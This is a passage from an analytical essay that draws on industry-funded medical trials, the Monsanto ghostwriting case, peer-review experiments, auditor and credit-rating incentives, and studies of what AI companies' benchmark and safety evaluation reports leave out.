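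Very large trials often find no significant benefit on their main outcome. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 of the largest trials in medicine, and only 33 of them found one.

These trials were also publicly funded, so they provide little direct evidence about companies. Industry contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, nearly all of which still found no benefit. If Kaplan and Irvin are right about registration, publicly funded academics had also been choosing their outcomes to suit the data, and a rule aimed only at companies would not have applied to them.

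### A safety review that the manufacturer helped write

In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of the safety of glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. Its three listed authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, did not work for Monsanto, which made Roundup. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In the acknowledgements they thanked Monsanto scientists for their support but did not say that any of those scientists had written part of the article.

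Evidence that Monsanto employees had helped write a 2000 review of Roundup's safety emerged in 2017, when lawsuits by people who believed Roundup had given them cancer made internal company emails public. In a 2015 email, Monsanto scientist William Heydens proposed saving money on a new paper by having employees write it while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way. The New Lede's *Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) describes another email, sent shortly after the review came out, that congratulated seven employees on three years of work that included writing.

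The journal did not retract the review for another eight years. Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes found that it was among the most-cited 0.1% of works on glyphosate, and that most of the papers citing it did not indicate its origins. Their Undark article, *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025), describes a dispute among Wikipedia's editors. Some wanted to remove the review or note who had written it. Others defended its inclusion because it had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and had not been retracted.

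Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review in July 2025. Martin van den Berg, one of its two chief editors, said that this was the first complaint to reach him directly, and that the journal could have acted as early as 2017. The editors finished their investigation in a month, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). The retraction notice appeared that November. Van den Berg objected to the hidden authorship and to the review's reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies for its conclusion about cancer, although other studies existed.

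Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that the paper's acknowledgements described Monsanto's role adequately. Williams's college told *Science* magazine in 2017 that it had found no evidence of a breach of its ghostwriting rules. In July 2026, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues called on the journal to reinstate the paper in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*. They argue that nobody has shown a scientific flaw in the paper, that it disclosed the limits on access to data, and that regulators who saw all the evidence reached similar conclusions.

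They are right that the retraction doesn't show glyphosate to be dangerous. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency considers it unlikely to cause cancer. But the article was a review, and its value depended largely on its authors' judgement about which studies to trust. Readers thought they were getting the judgement of three outsiders. Van den Berg has refused to reverse the decision.

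The publisher Taylor & Francis is now investigating two more papers on glyphosate, from 2013 and 2015, whose authors Heydens had mentioned as possible signatories. David Kirkland, an author of the 2013 paper, denies that it was ghostwritten, and Bayer points out that the 2015 paper openly listed a Monsanto employee among its authors. In Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026), another author of the 2015 paper defends it partly by saying that it passed peer review. That is a weak defence against a charge of ghostwriting, because reviewers can't tell from a manuscript who wrote it, and a journal had accepted the 2000 review too. The Stanford researcher John Ioannidis told the news agency AFP, in a story carried by TerraDaily, that the literature probably contains many such papers, but that they are very difficult to find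 without going deep into court cases.

### The case for industry research

Trials are expensive, and a company has little reason to pay for one if it expects its drug to fail. Public funders are more likely to pay for trials where nobody knows which treatment is better. This difference is a reasonable explanation for some of the companies' success, and Kaplan and Irvin suggest it as a reason why industry trials may succeed more often than the NHLBI's. It could lead industry-funded studies to favour the product more often even if every one of them were honest and complete.

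Companies can also point to the quality of their trials, which the Cochrane review found at least as sound as independent ones on the standard criteria. This defence is weaker for articles that summarise other people's trials. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* found that the industry-supported ones had poorer methods on average, often because they failed to describe possible sources of bias in the trials they pooled.

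Turner and colleagues compared two accounts of the same antidepressant trials, so sponsors' choice of promising drugs can't explain the differences they found. It also doesn't explain why conclusions matched results less often in the manufacturers' studies. It better explains the ratio of 1.27 for favourable results. But that ratio combines the effect of honestly choosing promising drugs with the effects of anything else a sponsor might do, so the ratio alone is not enough to tell how much of the difference is bias.

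*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues more firmly that industry funding biases studies towards the sponsor's product, even after researchers control for flaws in the methods. It attributes this bias to the choice of question, the conduct of the study and incomplete reporting. The passive smoking regression fits that view, but controlling for methods does not rule out that the sponsor picked a better product to test.

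### Which parts carry over to AI

These ratios can't be applied to AI launch posts, because they compare funded studies with independent ones, and almost all the scores in a launch post come from the developer. The antidepressant study is a closer parallel, because companies ran those trials on their own products and then decided what to publish. Turner and colleagues could measure the selection only because the FDA had a list of the trials, with a plan for each one. Without a similar list of an AI company's benchmark runs, an outsider can't calculate what share of them the launch post left out.

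Repeating a test is much easier in AI than in medicine. The older antidepressant trials typically had about 150 patients each, so a sceptical doctor could not rerun one the way a rival company can rerun a public benchmark. But easy repetition also weakens preregistration. An AI company could run a public benchmark in an afternoon, see the result and then register the test as if it were new, while a drug company would struggle to do this in secret with a large trial. Registration would therefore work better for tests whose questions the AI company has never seen.

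Critics of AI companies have less time to correct the record before a product is replaced. Glyphosate was still on sale when the journal retracted the 2000 review, so the correction still mattered to farmers and regulators. Many AI models would have been replaced several times in the eight years between the emails and the retraction. Even the month the journal's editors took to investigate is a substantial part of the period when a new model gets the most attention.

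Slow investigations could still influence a company's later behaviour. The 2008 antidepressant study appeared years after most of the drugs were approved, but it still embarrassed an industry that had more drugs to sell. An AI company that habitually leaves out its worst benchmark results will probably do so again with its next model. A study of several generations of models could expose the habit, even if it came too late to help customers of the first.

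Hidden authorship, like undisclosed funding, matters mainly for third-party evaluations. If an outside evaluator put its name to text or analysis the developer had supplied, readers would be misled about who produced it, as readers of the glyphosate review were, and a peer reviewer would be no better able to tell.

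## Experiments on peer reviewers, disclosure and auditors

The antidepressant articles and the glyphosate review show that misleading work can get through peer review, but not how many faults reviewers usually catch or whether another safeguard would have caught more. Researchers have tested peer review by planting errors in manuscripts, sending one paper to two committees and varying what reviewers know about the authors. Another team changed who chose and paid the auditors of several hundred Indian factories.

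### Planted errors

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues published a trial with reviewers for the BMJ. They added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to about 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses.

Some of the reviewers saw the authors' names and others didn't, and some had to sign their reports. Neither condition significantly changed the number of weaknesses they found. One group received the paper as a routine request, without knowing about the study, and did no better than the rest. It is therefore unlikely that reviewers did badly only because they knew the paper was a test.

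*Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory journals, describes a study that Sara Schroter and colleagues published in 2008. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three accepted papers and sent them to more than 600 BMJ reviewers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. On average, they spotted between 2.58 and about 3 of the nine major errors.

Journals usually consult more than one reviewer, which helps catch more errors. If each reviewer finds 2.58 of the nine errors, and every error is equally easy to spot, two reviewers working independently would find about 4.4 between them and three would find about 5.7. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because some errors are more obvious than others and a second reviewer would often report the same ones as the first.

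Schroter's team also assigned some of the BMJ's reviewers to a workshop or a self-teaching package. According to ASAPbio, a nonprofit that works on scientific publishing, both groups then found significantly more major errors than untrained reviewers did. The benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection.

Later reviews of the evidence are only slightly more encouraging. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review of biomedical journals* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, although the results varied a lot between trials. Cochrane has since reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may help reviewers detect slightly more errors. Emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how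 completely authors report their work.

Editors may gain more by choosing reviewers well. Editors at the medical journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* rate every review on a five-point scale. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports a correlation of 0.53 between this kind of rating and a reviewer's ability to find deliberate errors in a test manuscript. The correlation is far from perfect, but the ratings would let an editor avoid some of the weakest reviewers.

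Experiments with planted errors can't measure how much peer review deters mistakes. The researchers added the errors after the authors had finished the paper, so nobody knows how many mistakes the authors had already fixed because they expected experts to read it. An AI company might likewise describe its test setup more carefully, or drop a weak claim, if it knew a reviewer would read the report.

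All the planted errors were also visible in the manuscript, unlike a benchmark run that a company has left out. Reviewers of an AI evaluation could rerun a public benchmark, so these trials show more about how well reviewers find errors by reading than about how well they could check a company's scores by rerunning the test.

### Two committees for the same paper

Researchers who review AI evaluations would often also review for machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on which reviewers a paper gets.

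Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back at the experiment they ran as programme chairs of the NeurIPS conference in 2014. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and sent each to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (26%). Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

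Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of this came from personal opinion. Their model divides a reviewer's score into the quality that all reviewers see in the paper (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general tendency to mark high or low (0.24), and the reviewer's own view of that paper (1.27). After the chairs corrected for generous and harsh markers, personal opinion made up about half of the remaining variance (1.27 out of 2.55).

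The 2021 programme chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* The two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. As in 2014, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions as in 2014, but its decisions were not noticeably less consistent.

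Some of this disagreement doesn't matter for AI evaluations. Conference reviewers have to judge whether a paper is new and interesting enough, whereas a reviewer of a company's benchmark scores would mainly judge whether the scores were sound. When the chairs asked the people in charge of the committees about the split decisions, 48% of the responses described a borderline paper. If borderline recommendations count as agreement, the rate of disagreement falls from 23% to 16%.

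But sometimes one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method. Four papers accepted by one committee were ultimately rejected for what the chairs considered a fatal flaw. Reviewers also disagreed about which papers needed an ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

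The experiment may slightly exaggerate the inconsistency, because authors had to answer two sets of reviews and some put more effort into the copy that had better reviews. For 50 papers, the authors left comments only on the copy with the higher average score.

Reviewers can also agree without being accurate. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both just counted a paper's references. To test accuracy, they checked how many citations the 2014 submissions had received seven years later. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations, but among rejected papers, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence better than soundness, but if reviewers of AI evaluations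 have the same strengths and weaknesses, peer review would be more useful for weeding out sloppy reports than for deciding which of two competent ones to believe.

The two NeurIPS experiments are still the only direct measurements of this kind, according to Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*. Huang used a statistical model to simulate second committees for 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025 at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend over time, though annual submissions grew about 24-fold. These figures are probably a little low. When Huang tested the model against the 2021 experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers, it predicted 21.9% disagreement with four reviewers per paper, while the real committees had disagreed on 26.6%.

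Inconsistent reviewing gives authors a reason to resubmit rejected papers. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. More than a third of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues. Many no doubt deserved to, but a company could submit a rejected evaluation to one venue after another until one accepted it, as the seller of a bad investment shops for a rating, and then advertise it as peer reviewed without mentioning the rejections.

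### Telling reviewers about conflicts of interest

Medical journals collect disclosures of authors' conflicts of interest so that others can take them into account. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) tested whether reviewers do this. The trial covered 1,480 manuscripts that 838 people reviewed for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* between 2014 and 2018. The researchers randomly chose which reviewers would see the authors' full ICMJE disclosure forms.

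Reviewers who saw the forms gave the manuscripts an average of 2.74 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 2.70 from those who didn't. For manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both were the opposite of what one would expect if reviewers were marking authors down for conflicts. The forms also made no significant difference to seven other ratings of quality. It didn't seem to matter whether the authors' money came from a company or a government.

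The reviewers considered conflicts of interest important and believed that disclosure would affect their judgement. But when the researchers asked them what score they would have given under the other condition, their answers averaged 2.67, almost the same as their actual average of 2.69.

UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019), an announcement from a university involved in the trial, suggests that reviewers lacked clear guidelines on how to use the disclosures. This is plausible, because a reviewer who reads that a drug company paid the lead author can hardly know how many points to take off. The trial didn't test any guidelines, so it is unclear whether better ones would help.

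Ignoring the forms may even have been reasonable, because the Cochrane review of industry sponsorship found that manufacturers' studies did no worse than independent ones on the standard checks. If the bias comes from the choice of question or from missing results, reviewers would need to know what to ask the authors for, as well as who paid them.

The trial involved one journal and measured only what reviewers did. All authors had to declare their conflicts of interest, whether or not reviewers saw the declarations, so the trial can't show whether the requirement discourages some people from taking money they would have to declare. Editors may also use the disclosure forms even if reviewers don't.

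### Telling readers about conflicts of interest

Some readers do react to disclosure. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that differed in their rigour and in who had paid for them. The doctors trusted a trial less if a drug company had funded it, and they were less willing to prescribe the drug. This was true for rigorous trials as well as weak ones, so patients could lose out if their doctors were slow to accept good evidence.

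Other trials have found that disclosure has little or no effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts of randomized controlled trials* found no evidence that disclosure had a large impact on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation of clinical trial results* describes a similar experiment in which Dutch psychiatrists read about a fictitious antipsychotic drug. Disclosing that a company had funded the trial didn't change how reliable or relevant they thought it was, which was inconsistent with their stated attitudes to the drug industry. They were more sceptical if the result was positive. Psychiatrists with more scientific experience found the trial less credible, while those who saw drug company representatives or received company funding found it more credible.

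All three experiments measured how doctors reacted to a summary of a trial, not what they later prescribed. Together they suggest that a funding statement can make readers more cautious, but doesn't do so reliably.

Disclosure can also affect the person who discloses. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Advisers paid more for high guesses gave more biased advice when the guesser knew about their incentive than when it was secret. The guessers discounted this advice, but not by enough, so disclosure left them worse off.

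Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. An adviser who has warned the other person may feel less guilty about exaggerating. The adviser may also exaggerate more to compensate, because they expect the other person to discount the advice.

The experiment leaves out much of what normally restrains an adviser. The participants dealt with each other briefly, had no reputation to protect and could not open the jar and count the coins. A benchmark score is easier to check, since somebody can usually rerun the test. The experiment is more like a third-party evaluator's written judgement, for example that a model is too weak to help with a serious cyberattack. Readers can't easily check such a judgement, and an evaluator who has disclosed a payment from the developer may feel freer to be generous.

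### Changing who appoints and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause a lot of pollution must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Under the system's formal safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row and could lose their certificates for false reports.

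Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the reports unreliable. Auditors and factories said an audit could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. That was well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably skipped some of them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement in an experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers picked the auditors by lottery and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay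 to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat visits earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also arranged repeat visits to some plants under the old system, where auditors weren't expecting them. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for fine particles in the air, but the repeat visits found 59% above it. A suspiciously large share of the auditors' readings also fell just below the limit. The table shows the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

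| | Auditors' readings | Repeat visits |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed a plant meeting the standard. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, as the 39% in the table suggests.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time. Their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the plants in the new system. These firms reported differently depending on who had hired them and whether anyone might check, so the improvement can't be due only to more honest firms signing up for the experiment.

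About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because they released less water pollution. Part of this difference came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many were still over the limit.

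Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator used its powers. It rarely threatened to close a plant, or cut off its electricity or water, if a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70% of cases. In the year before the study, it had disconnected about a tenth of the plants at least once. The worst polluters therefore had the most to lose from honest audits. If the regulator had not acted on the reports, the auditors might still have become more honest, but the factories would have had much less reason to clean up.

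The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because auditors could have kept the extra money and continued making up readings. Repeat visits alone would have left auditors with a reason to be lenient, since the factories would still have chosen whom to hire.

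The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people making the repeat visits might have started colluding with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate an extra cost of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300.

### Who pays for credit ratings

Finance has a longer record of what happens when the payer changes, though without random assignment. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the organisations that issue the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change in 1970.

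Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. When issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds on which S&P had a stronger incentive to please the issuer, because it could expect higher fees or the bond was of lower quality.

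This pattern makes it less likely that S&P had simply become more optimistic about the whole economy. But Jiang and colleagues studied one switch by one agency, and S&P may have changed its methods for riskier bonds at about the same time for other reasons. The comparison also doesn't show which agency was right, since S&P's earlier ratings could have been too harsh.

In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each firm before and after the Egan-Jones Ratings Company began covering it. Egan-Jones is paid by investors, whereas S&P is paid by issuers. After Egan-Jones began coverage, S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in the firm's credit risk, and its rating changes became more informative to investors. The market also reacted more strongly to those changes, according to a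 digest by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. The presence of an outside rater seems to have improved S&P's work even though issuers still paid for it.

However, Egan-Jones chose which firms to cover. If it picked firms that were already attracting more interest from investors, S&P might have watched them more closely anyway.

Outside ratings may also deter firms from hiding bad news. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* found that managers voluntarily disclosed more negative information once Egan-Jones covered their firm. The effect was stronger where managers had more reason to conceal it and where agencies paid by issuers tended to inflate ratings. This study comes closer to measuring deterrence than any of the planted-error trials, although its result also depends on which firms Egan-Jones chose to cover.

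Ratings paid for by investors are not necessarily better. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that ratings from S&P, which issuers pay, were stricter and more accurate than those from Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Investors can also benefit from high ratings. Some must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so they gain if a risky bond with a high return is rated well. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which would suit such investors.

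An AI evaluator funded by customers could have a similar problem if, for example, those customers had already built products on a particular model and wanted it to look good. But Egan-Jones improved S&P's work by giving investors another opinion to compare it with, and it did not have to be more accurate than S&P to do so. Independent benchmark results might put the same kind of pressure on AI companies' own scores, even if the independent testers also make mistakes.

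### Reviewing reports compared with changing incentives

BMJ reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors in the papers they read, and the Gujarat reform removed about four-fifths of the false readings. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the reviewers were looking for other people's existing mistakes and the reform stopped many auditors from making false reports at all. Even so, the results support changing who appoints, pays and checks the tester over asking more experts to read the finished report.

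Gujarat also gives some idea of what reading reports alone can do, since the regulator already received every audit report. It considered the reports unreliable, so its review was mostly a formality. A more careful reader would also have struggled, because a reading slightly below the limit at a single plant is not suspicious. The problem became obvious only when the researchers compared hundreds of readings and saw how many fell in the same narrow range.

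A peer reviewer who receives a single report from an AI company, like someone reading a single audit, cannot see patterns that might appear across many reports, such as new models beating the best rival by a small margin unusually often. Such a pattern would be a reason to investigate but not proof of wrongdoing, because a company may honestly wait to release a model until it is ahead.

Developers run the tests behind most published AI scores themselves, so there is no outside auditor to reassign. Repeat visits would be easier to copy. An outside body could pick a fifth of a company's advertised scores at random and rerun those tests without warning. This would work only for tests whose results someone else can measure again, and the company would need to supply the exact model and test setup.

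Repeat tests would still not reveal what a company had left out. Auditors in Gujarat had to report on a set list of pollutants, so they could not leave out the ones on which a factory did badly. AI companies choose their own benchmarks, so an equivalent system would need a set list of tests and a way to make companies report all of them. Even in Gujarat, where the regulator could close a plant for failing to submit an audit, around 30% of plants did not submit one in each year of the study. Some had a legitimate reason, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to submit one.

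## What AI companies' evaluation reports leave out

Outsiders have no list of the tests an AI company has run, but they can check what its published results leave out. Several research teams did this in 2025 and 2026.

### Settings needed to repeat a test

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the shared repository that the results came from. Contributors convert scores from leaderboards, papers and test logs into a standard record, which shows whether the model's developer or someone else ran the test. The record also has a field for each test setting, which contributors leave blank if they don't know the setting.

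Reuel and colleagues sorted the results into 50,461 entries, each for one model on one measure of one benchmark. They checked whether each entry included the settings an outsider would need to rerun the test. For ordinary tests, they required only the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For agentic tests, they also required the software that ran the model, the evaluation plan and the limits on the evaluation.

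At least one required field was blank in 96.5% of entries. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, so at least 89% lacked both. Every agentic entry lacked the plan and the limits.

The repository had results from both the developer and a third party for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The third parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained 0.0%.

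These figures describe the repository's records, which may leave out details that were in the original reports. If a company gave the temperature in a footnote and nobody copied it, the study counted it as missing. This probably affects developers more, because their results tend to come from documents written for people rather than from test logs. A few large sources can also dominate the total. When Batzner and colleagues gave equal weight to each of the repository's 31 reporting formats, an average of 23% of records included the temperature, which is much higher than the figure for all entries but still low.

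When a report leaves out a test setting, an outsider who repeats the test and gets a different score can't tell whether the company made a mistake or used another setting. The reported score may still be accurate.

A poor test can also have a complete record. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present complete records as proof of a good evaluation. Even a complete record doesn't show which benchmarks a company left out.

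Academic papers also leave out test settings. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine and law. Only 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning models disclosed whether the model's reasoning mode was on, and 18.4% of all full texts gave the date of the test. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) cites another audit, which found that 75% of 55 papers on systems built with language models did not report how they controlled for randomness. Academic review of launch posts would therefore not guarantee that companies disclosed their settings unless editors required it.

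### When several organisations report a score

In the Evaluation Cards data, 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark had results from only one party. That party was often a third party rather than the developer. For example, third parties reported 87% of the 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5. Results reported only by the developer were most common on agentic benchmarks, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. This is unfortunate because the test setup affects agentic scores the most.

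In 181 cases, more than one organisation reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark. The scores differed by more than 5% of the measure's range in 94 of these cases (51.9%), which is more than five points on a test scored from 0 to 100.

Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure. They found such a gap in only 7.2% of the about 900 combinations of a model and a benchmark that had results from more than one party. Presumably many of the 900 had no scores that could be compared on the same measure, so the lower figure doesn't show that the other 92.8% agreed. The higher figure comes from only 181 cases, which are unlikely to be typical of the whole repository.

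Even a large gap between two published scores doesn't show which organisation is right. Batzner and colleagues mention that Meta's LLaMA 65B had published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The difference came from the software used to run the test. The repository keeps both scores as valid records because each is correct for its own setup.

Chance can also produce a gap of five points on a short test. When Epoch AI ran the same setup repeatedly on GPQA Diamond, scores varied by at least that much. Reuel and colleagues' threshold is the same regardless of how many questions a test has.

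Some of the gaps may come from errors in matching names. Reuel and colleagues checked samples of their software's decisions and found that the software identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. If it treats two different benchmarks as one, it can report a disagreement where none exists. In one of their examples, one organisation reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and another reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same model.

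### Comparisons with rival models

*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 developers' reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Eight reports included a third-party evaluation. In eight, the developers re-ran all the rival models under one setup, while in 22 they copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere. Only the report on Mistral 7B, a French model from 2023, included both a third-party evaluation and re-run scores for all the rivals.

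The sample goes back to 2020 and includes models from academic and nonprofit teams, so it doesn't only reflect recent commercial practice. But the 26 reports from 2024 onwards look similar. Four of them included a third-party evaluation, six re-ran the tests on all the rival models, and 13 copied at least some scores.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, each coded all 40 reports and had to support every answer with a quotation, which a script then looked for in the text. Their answers about third-party evaluation matched for 93% of the reports, those about re-running rivals for 85%, and those about copying scores for 82%. A third model, xAI's Grok 4.7, settled the disagreements. No human has checked the coding yet, so each count could be wrong by a few reports.

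Developers sometimes have to copy a score because they cannot run a rival's model. Türkoğlu recommends that reports at least mark which scores are copied.

The lack of third-party evaluation in these reports also matters less for open-weight models, because outsiders can download and test them after release. But buyers who read only the launch report won't see those results.

### Safety tests and the conclusions drawn from them

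Developers also test whether their models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. A low score on these tests is good news for the company. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, gives a checklist of what a report on such tests should contain, including the number of questions, how the developer ran the model and how well human experts did.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three authors had helped write the checklist. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing.

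Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria, counting a criterion as met if at least one report satisfied it, at least in part, for at least one test. None met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing in full how the developer got the best performance out of the model, and stating what results would have changed the company's conclusion. No single report came close to 16. The o3 report did best on a test about laboratory protocols, where it met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. The Opus 4 report's best result was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was five of 19.

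Some omissions changed how the results looked. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a version of a practical virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later published a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer, and there o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated in the o3 report which version it used, but a reader would have needed to know the test well to realise that this version might be too easy to show a difference between the two models.

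The Gemini report gave no human scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added them from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was roughly level with them on the rest. However, the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so the comparison on that test favors the model.

These three reports were among the most detailed of their time. The checklist covers only benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that these made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI thought too little information had been published about the other tests to work out what their results meant.

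Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, criticized the same three companies more broadly. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat experts on three of the four biology tests, but OpenAI didn't explain why it concluded that o3 was still below its danger threshold. Google DeepMind didn't say what results would change its mind about Gemini. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant.

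The companies could still have been right, since a model that answers questions better than an expert can't necessarily guide a novice through laboratory work, and the companies may have unpublished evidence. Stein-Perlman argues that they gave readers the scores and the conclusion without the reasoning that connects them. The post includes no reply from the companies.

Stein-Perlman also argues that companies make their models look weaker than they are by giving them too few tools or attempts. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman describes such examples as cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for anyone to check systematically.

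A company can avoid some of this criticism by assuming that its model has dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI treated its next major model, GPT-5, as highly capable in biology and chemistry. It then had to persuade readers only that its safeguards were adequate, not that the model fell short of that level.

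### Whether reporting improved in 2026

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* praised OpenAI for strong external testing and Anthropic for solid evaluations that made a serious effort to draw out its models' capabilities. But it said Anthropic should replace its qualitative danger thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. Stein-Perlman had made a similar complaint about unexplained thresholds a year earlier.

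The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, also fell from 58 to 40, according to Gringras and Salahshoor. The index covers other subjects too, such as training data, so the fall doesn't show that evaluation reports in particular got worse.

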